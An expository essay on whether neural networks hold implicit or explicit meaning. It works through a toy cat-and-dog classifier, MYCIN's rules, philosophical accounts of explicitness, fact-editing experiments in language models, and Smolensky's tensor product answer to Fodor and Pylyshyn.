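# Implicit and Explicit Meaning in Neural Networks, and What Modularity Would Have to Add

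## What it means to say that the network itself is the representation

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples and stores what it learns as a large collection of numbers. Earlier artificial-intelligence programs stored knowledge as rules and sentences that a person could read. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about what this difference implies. Some hold that a network has no separate representation for each thing it has learned, because the network itself is the representation. On that view, the network's meaning is only implicit, and a builder must add something before people or other programs can use that meaning. But "the network itself" can refer to several things, and the view is more plausible for some of them than for others.

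### How a network computes

A network consists of units, each with a number called its activation. The units are arranged in layers. Input units take their values from outside, output units hold the result, and any units in between are hidden units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. One unit's influence on another is the first unit's activation times the weight of the connection (Smolensky, 1988). A positive weight pushes the receiving unit up and a negative weight pushes it down. The receiving unit adds up these influences and passes the sum through a simple function.

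For example, a very small classifier might tell cats from dogs using three input units, one each for pointy ears, a long muzzle and slit pupils. Each unit is 1 if the animal has the feature and 0 if not. Two hidden units, A and B, receive these values through the following weights.

| Input unit | Weight to A | Weight to B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointy ears | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Long muzzle | −0.4 | +0.8 |
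| Slit pupils | +0.5 | −0.2 |

If the sum at a hidden unit is negative, the unit's activation is zero. The output is A's activation minus 0.9 times B's, and a positive output means "cat". An ordinary cat has pointy ears and slit pupils, so A is 1.1, B is 0.1, and the output is 1.01. A German shepherd has pointy ears and a long muzzle, so A is 0.2, B is 1.1, and the output is −0.79, which means "dog".

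Real networks get their weights through training. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, training starts from random weights, runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the formula for a connection into an output unit: the change in weight is a small learning rate, times the error, times the activation of the sending unit. If a cat should score 1 but scores 0.2, the error is 0.8, so with a sending activation of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.04. For connections further back, backpropagation works out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error and adjusts its incoming weights to match. This kind of training is called gradient descent.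 After many thousands of such steps, the network usually handles the training examples well, and often new ones too. A practical image classifier starts from the brightness of pixels instead of ready-made facts about ears, and it may have millions of weights, but it uses the same kind of arithmetic.

### How an expert system stores a rule

An expert system holds a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. One of the best known is MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on infections. It grew to about 500 rules, according to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. One of them, RULE036, says that if an organism is gram-negative (a laboratory staining result), rod-shaped and anaerobic, then it is bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.6. The rule is a short piece of code, and MYCIN can also print it as an English sentence.

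When the program needs to identify an organism, it retrieves the list of rules relevant to identity and tries them. It can also inspect a rule without running it, because stored templates show which slot in a clause holds the attribute and which holds the value. This lets it find the rules about blood cultures when a doctor asks for them.

A rule base for pets might contain the entry "pointy ears, therefore cat", with a certainty attached. Someone could find that entry, print it, change its certainty or delete it. The small classifier has no such entry. Its pointy-ears unit feeds both A, which counts towards cat, and B, which counts towards dog, so the effect of pointy ears depends on the animal's other features. They raise the score of an animal with slit pupils from 0.5 to 1.01, but lower the score of an animal with a long muzzle from −0.72 to −0.79. Anyone who has the weights can calculate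 these effects, but no single item in the network is the rule, or even a more careful version of it.

### Three things that go by the name of representation

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, points out that people use "representation" both for a whole trained model and for the patterns of activation inside it, and that the word's meaning changes between these uses. Researchers who study the inside of a network usually use the word in a functional sense, for a state with identifiable effects on behaviour. Philosophers of science more often mean a relation in which a model stands for some target in the world, as a scale model stands for a bridge. The weights are neither the whole network nor a pattern of activation, so they need separate mention.

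*The trained network as a whole* is a function from inputs to outputs. The classifier's inputs stand for features of animals and its output for a kind of animal, so it is reasonable to say that the whole function represents something about cats and dogs. Duede accepts this for deep networks in general but doubts that their parts represent parts of the target. Nearly every term in a linear regression has a meaning that one can state, but Duede compares deep networks to physicists' lattice-gas models of fluids, which reproduce the large-scale flow although their grid and update rules correspond to nothing in a real liquid. Duede also considers a stronger reading, which takes the idea that the network is the representation most literally. On this reading, every weight helps represent every content, so only the entire function represents any one of them.

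*The weights* are the numbers that training produces. They are not quite the same as the function, because if A and B swapped places and kept their connections, the list of weights would change but every output would stay the same. The best-known argument about weights comes from the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon, who in 1990 trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions, among them "Dogs have fur". Training stopped once the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained a second network on the same 16 propositions and one more.

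In a semantic network, an older kind of memory model with a node for each proposition, adding the proposition would have taken one extra node, and the rest could have stayed the same. Here the weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no part of the second corresponded to the added proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that the network stored its information holistically, and that it makes no sense to ask whether its representation of one particular proposition helped produce an answer. They called their networks "tiny toys" and limited the argument to networks whose hidden units are hard to interpret individually, granting that other networks are different. Within those limits, we can fairly say that the weights represent all 16 propositions together.

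*The activation pattern* changes with the input, while the weights stay the same. The classifier's hidden units have activations of 1.1 and 0.1 for the cat, and 0.2 and 1.1 for the German shepherd. Since the pattern lasts for only one input and the network persists, the two cannot be identical. The network can also have a different pattern for each input, something the weights seemed to lack. An early example is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it developed one characteristic pattern for consonants and another for vowels, each running across all of its hidden units.

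A statement that is true of a network's weights can be false of its activations. Ramsey and colleagues argued that networks which store the same proposition need not have anything in common that connectionist theory could describe. Yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that networks with the same layout but different random starting weights often group their hidden patterns in similar ways, such as placing nouns near other nouns and away from verbs. *Reading Made-Up Minds* discusses the old complaint that a network is a wall of meaningless numbers, a version of which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pressed in 1988. The essay observes that people who manage to read content out of a network do so mostly from the activations. Deciding whether an activation pattern counts as explicit content requires a separate test for explicitness.

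### Localist and distributed codes

Activation patterns can carry their contents in a localist or a distributed code. In a localist code, each content has its own unit. In a distributed code, each content is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many contents. Four units that can only be on (1) or off (0) are enough to show the difference.

| Animal | Localist code | Distributed code |
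|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1000 | 1100 |
| Dog | 0100 | 1010 |
| Horse | 0010 | 0011 |
| Pig | 0001 | 0110 |
| Fox | no unit left | 1001 |
| Rabbit | no unit left | 0101 |

The localist column is easy to read because the first unit means "cat" and nothing else, but it can represent only four animals. The distributed column, with two units on for each animal, can represent six. It also tolerates damage better. If the first unit fails, the localist pattern for a cat becomes 0000, the same as for no animal, while the six distributed patterns still differ from one another in the remaining three units.

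The drawback is that a reader can learn little from a single unit. The first unit in the distributed column is on for cat, dog and fox, so it might stand for "eats meat". The second is on for cat, pig and rabbit, and no obvious word covers those three.

Whether a network's code is localist or distributed depends partly on the content being represented. The input layer of the small classifier is localist for features, because one unit represents pointy ears, and distributed for animals, because describing a cat takes all three units. Hidden units are usually harder to interpret, because training tends to produce distributed patterns rather than give each unit its own feature.

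### Two claims that people run together

Much of the discussion of meaning in networks combines two claims that don't come from a single author. The implicitness claim is that a network has only implicit meaning, in that someone can work out contents from its states or behaviour, but nothing in it stands for each content separately. The modularity claim is that the way to get explicit symbolic content (reusable items that stand for things and combine by rules) is to divide the network into modules, which are parts with separate jobs.

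The implicitness claim came out of the debate between connectionists, who explain thought by networks of this kind, and classicists, who explain it by the processing of symbols, and it is still disputed. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a wide range of models lack explicit symbolic structure but have it implicitly in their internal vectors (their activations, written as lists of numbers). The paper treats this as a reason to keep symbols in theories of cognition, so it does not use "implicit" to mean "absent". *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), by contrast, denies that networks by default represent the separate constituents of a content such as "Ann introduced Bill to Claire".

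The modularity claim comes more from engineering. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017), a survey of systems that combine networks with logic, describes modularity as common in such systems and useful for understanding and maintaining them, but "not a strict necessity", since a builder can also start with an unstructured network and let training shape it. This is much weaker than the claim that explicit content requires modules.

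Neither claim implies the other. Suppose someone splits the cat-and-dog classifier into an ear module and a muzzle module, each of which sends four numbers to a third part that decides. The ear module might still use a code like the distributed column above, which would be no easier to read than before. Now suppose someone trains the classifier in one piece and finds a hidden unit that is on exactly when the ears are pointy. That would be a strong candidate for explicit content, even without a separate ear module.

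### What depends on the answer

One practical reason the distinction matters is explanation. A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY in reply to a question, and the program would print the rule it was trying to apply. Scott, Clancey and colleagues say in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that printing the rule can be enough, provided that the rule adequately shows why the program acted as it did. A doctor who asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus learned that RULE033 requires a round organism and that this one was already known not to be round. If someone asks why the classifier calls the German shepherd a dog, the full answer is that 0.2 minus 0.99 is −0.79, and somebody still has to find out what A and B respond to.

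Even MYCIN was only partly explicit. It could read its own rules, but it did not read the interpreter that ran them. Scott and colleagues explain that a programmer used knowledge of how the interpreter worked to code the explanation routines, without writing that knowledge down as a rule.

Correcting the network raises a similar problem. According to van Melle, one advantage of rules is that an expert can add, delete or change one without drastically affecting the rest. Suppose instead that the owner of the classifier thinks pointy ears count for too much, and halves the weight from A to the output. The score of a fold-eared cat then drops from 0.5 to 0.25, although its ears are not pointy. In a network this small, the owner could do less harm by adjusting the two weights that leave the pointy-ears unit, but a network that starts from pixels has no such unit.

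Explicit rules can also be reused. MYCIN's consultation, explanation and knowledge-acquisition programs all worked from the same rules, because each program could process the form the rules were in. A second program that needed information about ears, but had access only to the classifier's hidden units, would receive a pair of numbers such as 1.1 and 0.1. The pair contains that information, since each of the eight possible combinations of the three features gives a different pair. But the second program would need a key to the eight pairs, or an equivalent formula, before it could use any of them.

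## How to tell explicit content from implicit content

The hidden units of the cat-and-dog classifier carry information about an animal's ears, but a second program would need a key to use it. Philosophers disagree about whether such information is explicit. Some look for an item inside the system that stands for the content, while others ask how much work it takes to extract the content. Both groups distinguish a content from its vehicle, the physical or numerical item that carries it. The vehicle of a written sentence is a row of ink marks. In a network, the vehicle might be a weight, the activation of one unit or a pattern across many units.

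### Stored, implied and built-in information

In the early 1980s the philosopher Daniel Dennett divided the information in a system into explicit, implicit and tacit. Information is explicit if the system contains a formula or string with that meaning and a mechanism that can read it. It is implicit if it follows logically from something explicit. Tacit information is know-how that comes from the way the system works rather than from a stored formula. Suppose a program's database contains the sentences "Rex is a German shepherd" and "All German shepherds are dogs". Both are explicit, and "Rex is a dog" is implicit even if nobody ever asks about it. The program's ability to draw that conclusion is tacit.

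Every system needs some tacit know-how, and de Sousa (1991), in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, uses a fable by Lewis Carroll to explain why. A tortoise accepts "p" and "if p then q", but refuses to accept q until Achilles writes down the rule that connects them. If Achilles adds the rule as a third premise, the tortoise can ask for a fourth that permits the use of the third, and so on forever. At some point a reasoner has to go from premises to conclusion without consulting another rule, as MYCIN's interpreter did.

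*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) examines information that a system has even though nothing in the system represents it. The paper starts with Dennett's story about a chess program. The designer of a competing program complained of it, "It thinks it should get its queen out early," although no such goal appeared anywhere in the program. Cummins describes several ways this could happen.

Content can be implicit in the order in which a program does things. A program that diagnoses faulty circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Reaching the instruction to check the capacitors then carries the information that the power supply works, and no entry in memory needs to record this. A chess program might consider its weakest pieces first and turn to a stronger piece whenever it finds no move that is aggressive enough. Aggressive moves are scarce in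 the opening, so it would often reach the queen too early.

Information can also depend on the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue station wagon" may lead a driver to a particular house, but nobody can work out the address from them without the streets or a map. The chess program's early queen moves might depend on its opponents in the same way, if good players regularly respond to its opening by drawing the queen out.

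Finally, a program can execute a rule without representing it. If the chess program runs the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", the queen will come out early, but Cummins denies that the program believes it should deploy the queen early. Similarly, a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. The chess program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it stores them and uses them as premises when it chooses a move.

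Cummins argues that the file on the computer's disk containing the instruction is a representation for the interpreter, a separate program that reads and runs it, and not for the chess program. Similarly, a file of weights is explicit for the software that runs the network, which reads each entry as a number such as 0.6, but that does not make anything about cats or dogs explicit.

### How much work it takes to read something

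Dennett's definition of implicit content covers everything that follows logically, however hard it is to work out. The difficulty matters because two ways of writing the same number can make different things easy to read. In 91, the digits are explicit and the factors are implicit. To find the factors, a reader has to try 2, 3 and 5, which fail, and then 7, which goes into 91 13 times. If the number is written as 7 × 13, the factors are explicit, but the reader has to multiply to get the digits. In base 13 the same number is written 70, meaning seven thirteens and no units, so both factors are easy to see.

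Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, defines explicitness partly by how much computation a creature needs to extract information from a representation. The less it needs, the more explicitly the representation encodes that information for that creature. The numeral 5 is a fully explicit way to write five. The fifth root of 3,125 is less explicit, and the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125 is even less so. But someone who has memorised the powers of 5 can recall either answer, so both expressions are more explicit for that person than for most people.

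On this view, explicitness is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Where a firm line is useful, Kirsh counts information as explicit if the reader can get it in constant time, meaning that the work stays below a fixed limit however large the case becomes. A reader can tell whether a numeral is odd from its last digit, no matter how long the numeral is, but finding its factors generally takes longer as the numeral grows.

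Many people think of explicit information as being like a word on a page. According to Steiner (2005) in *Mental Explicitness*, Kirsh identifies four properties behind this model. A word has a definite location and a determinate meaning, it keeps that meaning when moved to another sentence, and a reader can get at the meaning directly. Kirsh gives most weight to direct access, and warns against assuming that representations in a mind must share the other properties of words. Words can also be in plain view without making the meaning of a sentence explicit. Most readers have to work out that "Police police police police police" is a grammatical sentence, meaning that officers whom other officers supervise also supervise officers.

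### A separate vehicle or ease of use

Steiner contrasts two general accounts of when content is explicit. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who defend symbolic theories of the mind, hold that content is explicit when a distinct physical item encodes it by its form, as a written word does by its spelling. The philosophers Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin require only that the system can use the content easily and for a variety of purposes.

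Some important cases count as explicit under one answer but not the other. Suppose a network has learned that dogs have fur and can retrieve this fact at once, but the weights that help store it also help store many other facts. Clark and Clapin can call the fact explicit because the network can use it quickly, but Fodor and Pylyshyn cannot, because no separate item encodes it. Now suppose part of a visual system detects edges and sends a distinct signal to just one other process. Fodor and Pylyshyn can call the content of that signal explicit, but Clark and Clapin cannot, because nothing else in the system can use it.

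Steiner objects that ease of use depends more on the abilities of the whole system than on how it stores a particular content. A test based on ease of use also misses the difference between a content that a system could use and one that it is using, such as a phone number that someone knows and the same number while they are dialling it. Steiner proposes instead that a content is explicit at a given moment if a distinct structure has the function of carrying it at that moment. Distinct structures may share parts. In the four-unit distributed code, for example, the patterns for cat (1100) and dog (1010) differ even though they share their first unit. Overlap rules out explicitness only when exactly the same parts carry two contents at once. Weights often overlap in this way, so Steiner does not count what they store as explicit, although it still affects what the network does.

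This proposal has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how much computation it takes to read a content. An encrypted sentence has its own vehicle and a single content, but a program without the key can't use it. Explaining a network or connecting it to other systems calls for a definition that includes both requirements. In this most useful sense, a content is explicit if it has its own vehicle and the system or some other reader can use it with little further computation. Anyone who applies this definition has to say which reader they mean.

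### Whether a network can store one belief at a time

Ramsey and colleagues set a more demanding standard, based on how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. They argue that people commonly treat beliefs as functionally discrete (a person can gain or lose one while keeping the rest), semantically interpretable (each has a content) and causally active (a belief can bring about other beliefs and actions). They call this combination propositional modularity, a term unrelated to dividing a network into modules.

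For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Or suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he could conclude from either belief alone that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about whether he drew that conclusion from one belief, the other, or both.

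Such a question has no answer for Network A, the first of the two small networks that Ramsey and colleagues trained. Its weights store all 16 propositions together, so one cannot say that "Dogs have fur" was active on a given occasion while "Cats have paws" was idle. Ramsey and colleagues take no position on whether human memory works like this, but they conclude that if it does, beliefs as common sense understands them do not exist.

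The way Ramsey and colleagues coded the propositions suggests another reason why no one could find a separate belief. Each input has eight digits for the animal and eight for the attribute, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 followed by 00001111. The codes for scales, fins and gills each contain two 1s, those for fur, paws and legs contain four, and the one for fleas contains six. One rule therefore gives the right answer for all 16 propositions: cats and dogs have any attribute with four or more 1s, and fish have any attribute with exactly two. The rule also predicts two correct answers that Network A gave about propositions outside its training set, that cats have legs and that they do not have scales. Ramsey and colleagues do not report testing whether the network had learned the rule. If it had, it would have no separate record of "Dogs have fur" because the rule would already give the answer.

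### Replies from activation patterns and shared beliefs

Several philosophers replied that the separate beliefs are in the activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values are a point in a four-dimensional space, and each proposition has a different point. Ramsey and colleagues answered that activation patterns don't last as beliefs do. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they weren't thinking about it, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time.

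The next suggestion was that a belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the right pattern, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last, but deny that they are separate enough. Network A has a disposition to respond to each proposition, but these all depend on the same weights, so nobody can say that one disposition helped produce a particular answer while another did nothing.

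These answers count against the claim that a network stores separate beliefs, but they leave open whether a content can be explicit while the network is processing it. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, describe the weights as a network's only form of memory. A content might well have no vehicle of its own in the weights but gain one in the activations when an input calls it up. Even then, an activation pattern need not be a belief. Network A also has a pattern for "Fish have legs", which it classes as false. We can tell from the pattern which proposition the network has received, but we need the output to tell whether the network classes it as true.

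Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, questions the standard itself, arguing that ordinary beliefs are not strictly discrete because which belief a person has depends partly on the person's other beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues had already granted that nobody could believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators, so the disagreement is about how independent beliefs must be. If Corbi is right, overlapping storage does not show that a network has no beliefs, though it would still make it hard to remove one belief without changing others.

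Ramsey and colleagues also concede that a network might have separate codes that nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, making it very hard to find, yet someone who understands the system can still delete exactly that sentence. They admit that finding such codes in networks like theirs would seriously undermine their argument, but in 1990 they saw no reason to expect this. Researchers now search for hidden codes with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation pattern as a combination of a few features from a large learned list.

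### Rules that no state spells out

If Network A did learn the rule about counting 1s, no part of it contains a statement of the rule, but the rule does more than happen to fit the network's answers. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed the category of tacit knowledge for such cases. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) explains the proposal and applies it to modern networks. Dennett used "tacit" for any built-in know-how. Davies's category is narrower, because it requires a particular kind of causal structure inside the system.

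Davies places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system with explicit knowledge contains a statement of the rule and retrieves it when needed. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs match what the rule would predict, which is a weak requirement. As Budding points out, a network that classifies every cat and dog correctly might conform equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and to "slit pupils mean cat". Testing the network on a dog with slit pupils and floppy ears could show which rule its outputs match, but not what happens inside the network.

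Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding illustrates them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

The condition of semantic description requires the inputs and outputs to have meanings. Here they do, because the inputs are sentences about places and the outputs are names of cities.

The main condition is causal systematicity, which requires one common mechanism to handle all the inputs that share a pattern in meaning. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" should both lead to "Paris" through the same internal component. A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers without such a component. A researcher can tell the two networks apart by altering the part that produces one answer and checking whether the other answers about the Eiffel Tower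 change too.

The condition of syntactic structure requires the relevant inputs to share a physical property that triggers the common mechanism. "Syntactic" does not refer to grammar here. In the imaginary network, for example, one input unit might be on for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower and off for all others.

Davies thought that networks with distributed codes fail this condition. In such a network, the pattern for coffee in "a cup of coffee" can differ from the pattern for coffee in "drinking coffee", because each pattern also reflects the context. If the patterns for coffee have no single property in common, the same mechanism may not respond to all of them. A network that lacks syntactic structure may therefore also lack causal systematicity.

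### Whether language models meet Davies's conditions

Budding argues that large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can have tacit knowledge. These models learn by predicting the next word of a text. Their inputs and outputs are words, so they meet the condition of semantic description. Budding weakens Davies's condition of syntactic structure so that inputs with similar meanings only need to be close together in the model's space of vectors, rather than share an identical property. The embedding layer, which turns each word into a vector, tends to put words with similar meanings near one another. Budding argues that this closeness leads the model to process similar inputs in similar ways.

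The weaker condition is reasonable, but closeness is not enough by itself. "Paris" and "Berlin" are both European capitals and occur in similar sentences, so their vectors are probably fairly close, but a model has to treat them differently when someone asks about the Eiffel Tower. The coffee example works differently in these models. The embedding layer of a standard language model looks up the same vector for a word every time, and differences due to context arise in later layers. Davies's worry therefore applies mainly to those later layers, where most of the processing takes place. Closeness alone cannot establish whether two phrasings engage the same mechanism there, because that is a question about causes.

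The causal evidence that Budding relies on comes from fact-editing experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They first used a method called causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", which it correctly completed with "Paris". They then corrupted its activations until it no longer gave that answer, and restored the original activations one place at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back. The most important places were in the middle layers' multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that process the vector at each word position.

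Meng and colleagues treated such a component as a memory that receives a key and returns a value. The key is the activation pattern for the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value is a pattern that carries properties of the subject, including its location. Their editing method, rank-one model editing (ROME), changes the weights so that the old key returns a new value. If W is the table of weights, the edited table is

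W′ = W + uvᵀ

where u and v are lists of numbers. For any key k, the edit changes the output by u times the overlap between v and k. The method chooses v so that its overlap with the Eiffel Tower key is 1, and u so that it equals the new value minus the old one. That key then returns exactly the new value. A key with zero overlap returns the same value as before, and a key with an overlap of 0.3 has 30% of the change added to its output. This is one way in which an edit can spill over into other facts.

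After Meng and colleagues edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model also wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Their edits usually carried over to paraphrases and usually left unrelated facts unchanged. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that an MLP component acts as a common cause for many statements of the same fact, as causal systematicity requires.

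### Finding a fact and changing it

A 2023 study by Peter Hase and colleagues weakened that evidence. Budding reports that when Hase's team repeated the experiments, edits at other locations worked about as well as edits at the locations Meng and colleagues had chosen. The location causal tracing finds for a fact is therefore a poor guide to where best to edit it.

One reason may be that the two methods act on different things. Causal tracing restores activations while the model processes one prompt, so it finds places the information passes through, whereas ROME changes weights. Someone can redirect a parcel by relabeling it at any depot along its route, even if that depot didn't supply the original address. Likewise, a successful edit shows that a component can determine the answer after the change, but not that it stored the fact before.

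Budding acknowledges that causal tracing may not locate the relevant common causes, and suggests that a fact could be spread over several layers that do overlapping work. That would fit both sets of results. A group of layers could still be a common cause in Davies's sense, but it would be harder to identify, and harder to change without affecting other facts.

The editing experiments therefore support only part of the argument. An edit that carries over to many paraphrases is good evidence that those paraphrases share at least one stage of processing, which counts against separate memorisation of every sentence. It is weaker evidence that the shared stage is the model's record of the fact. The experiments are still enough to reject the claim that distributed networks cannot in principle have tacit knowledge. Finding out whether a given model has tacit knowledge of a given fact requires experiments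 on that model, and Budding notes that the evidence from Meng and colleagues concerns an early model, GPT-J.

Budding also separates two senses in which knowledge can be tacit. In the first sense, an observer needs special tools to find it. In the second, nobody could describe the underlying structure in meaningful terms, even in principle. If researchers used special tools to find exactly where a network implements a grammatical rule, the rule would be tacit in the first sense but explicit in the second. A claim that a network's knowledge is "only implicit" may therefore be about the network or only about the tools available for studying it.

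### Five tests for explicit content

These definitions and arguments provide five tests. A content can pass some and fail others, and most of the tests allow for degrees.

One test, which comes from Steiner's definition, is whether the content has *a vehicle of its own*, meaning an item that carries it without also carrying every other content. The item can be a pattern that shares units with other patterns. In the fault-diagnosis program, the information that the power supply works fails this test. Only the point the program has reached carries it, and that point equally carries the results of every other check that had to come first.

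Kirsh requires explicit content to be *easy to read*. Whether content meets this requirement depends on who or what reads it. A researcher with a decoding formula, the next layer of the same network and a separate program may need very different amounts of work to read the same content. The classifier's hidden units are easy to read only for someone who has the key to their eight pairs of values.

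One test for explicit content is whether it has a separate causal role. Ramsey and colleagues require that a belief be able to affect behaviour while others do not, and Davies requires that related outputs have a common cause. An experimenter can check both by changing the item thought to carry the content. Behaviour that depends on the content should change, and other behaviour should stay the same. A comment in a computer program is easy for people to read but fails this test, because the program runs the same way without it.

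*Recombination with other contents.* An item passes this test if it can be used in new combinations without losing its meaning. The test comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn, who, as de Sousa reports, observe that an animal able to perceive that a stands in some relation to b can generally also perceive that b stands in that relation to a. They call this property systematicity. De Sousa doubts that it requires language-like symbols, so the test leaves open what form the items take. The classifier's pointy-ears unit passes in a limited way. It can be on together with the slit-pupils unit, but the two cannot represent a scene in which one animal has pointy ears and another has slit pupils.

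*A settled reference.* There has to be a good answer to what the item stands for. This requirement comes from the determinate meaning that Kirsh finds in words, and Steiner likewise requires an explicit vehicle to have a single content. Budding describes an image classifier that recognised horses well. Researchers then found that all the horse pictures in its training data carried a watermark and that the network was responding to the watermark. An item inside such a network could have its own vehicle, be easy to read and control the output, and still deserve the label "watermark" more than "horse". Tests on horses without watermarks, and watermarks without horses, can settle which label fits the item's behaviour better. Explaining how any such item is connected to actual horses is the separate problem of grounding.

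## How vectors can carry structured meaning

The cat-and-dog classifier can register pointy ears and slit pupils at the same time, but it cannot represent which animal has which. Sentences pose the same problem. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, and only the arrangement shows which animal is chasing the other. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network can represent arrangement only by becoming a symbol system, and would then add nothing to the theory of thought. The replies led to a method for encoding structure in vectors and, in 2026, to experiments that looked for the same structure in language models.

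### The argument from systematic thought

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* starts from the systematicity of thought. We don't meet people who understand "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs".

Symbols would explain this. Suppose that a mind builds the thought that dogs chase cats out of separate symbols for dogs, chasing and cats, and that the thought's content depends on those symbols and their order. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* gives the example of "Mary loves John", whose content depends on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor". A mind that can build the thought that dogs chase cats then has everything it needs to build the thought that cats chase dogs, and vice versa.

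Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), gives the two conditions by which Fodor and Pylyshyn define such a system. First, complex representations must consist of simpler ones, and their content must depend on the parts and how they fit together. Second, the processes that work on these representations must respond to that structure. For example, a program that derives "A" from "A and B" meets the second condition if it works by finding the first part of any conjunction, whatever A and B are about.

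An ordinary network that can represent dogs chasing cats won't necessarily be able to represent cats chasing dogs. A builder could give it a unit for each, but could just as easily leave out the second. If minds were networks of this kind, it would be a coincidence that people can think both thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn want an explanation of why people who can think one can always think the other.

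Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that a network can explain systematicity only if it has structured representations and processes that respond to them. Such a network can explain systematicity only because it implements a symbol system, much as machine code implements a Pascal program. A theory of the network would then describe how thought is implemented and leave the symbolic theory of thought unchanged. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as implementations, and their opponents already agreed that a general-purpose computer can be built from simple threshold units.

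*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn: that specialised networks can be more systematic than they claimed, and that people can be less systematic. Paul Smolensky instead accepted that representations need structure, but denied that this reduces a network to an implementation of a symbolic system.

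Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that single units stand for features finer than any we have words for, and called the units' activities subsymbols. What a classical theory treats as one symbol is, in the network, a pattern over many units. The network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, so although it may seem to follow rules step by step when described coarsely, its behaviour will usually depart from them somewhere. If the rules only approximate what the network does, it does not implement them in the sense that a Pascal program does, by following them exactly unless the hardware fails.

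Fodor and Pylyshyn did not think subsymbols changed anything. They pointed out that classical theorists had long analysed speech sounds and word meanings into finer features. They also thought it made little difference to their argument whether a node was one unit or a pattern over many. Smolensky still needed a way for a pattern to show which word is the subject and which is the object, because finer parts alone do not show this.

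### Binding words to roles

Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network can join an element to its position. The simplest way to combine two vectors is to add them, but addition ignores order. If the vector for cats is (2, 1) and the vector for dogs is (1, 3), their sum is (3, 4) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

Smolensky's solution, which he first presented in 1987, is the tensor product representation. It gives a vector to each role as well as to each filler, the item that occupies the role. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). To bind cats to the subject role, multiply each number in the cats vector by each number in the role vector and arrange the results in a grid. The top row is 2, 0 and the bottom row is 1, 0. Dogs in the object role gives a top row of 0, 1 and a bottom row of 0, 3. Adding the two grids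 gives the representation of the whole sentence, or in symbols

T = Σ f ⊗ r

where f is a filler, r is its role and ⊗ is the tensor product. The verb would have a third role, which I leave out here to keep the grids small.

| Sentence | Plain sum | Tensor sum, top row | Tensor sum, bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (3, 4) | 2, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 4) | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |

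The two sentences now have different grids. Multiplying the first grid by the subject's role vector gives the subject of the first sentence. The top row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and the bottom row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1, so the result is (2, 1), the vector for cats. The same steps on the second grid give (1, 3), the vector for dogs.

With such simple role vectors, each word sits in its own column, much as written words sit side by side. Other role vectors mix the words together. If the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1), "cats chase dogs" has a top row of 3, 1 and a bottom row of 4, −2. Neither the cats vector nor the dogs vector appears in the grid, but both can be recovered. Multiplying the grid by half the subject's role vector gives (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 and (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, which is the cats vector. Recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning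 that none is a combination of the others. If both roles had the same vector, the grid would hold only the sum of the two words, with no record of which word was the subject.

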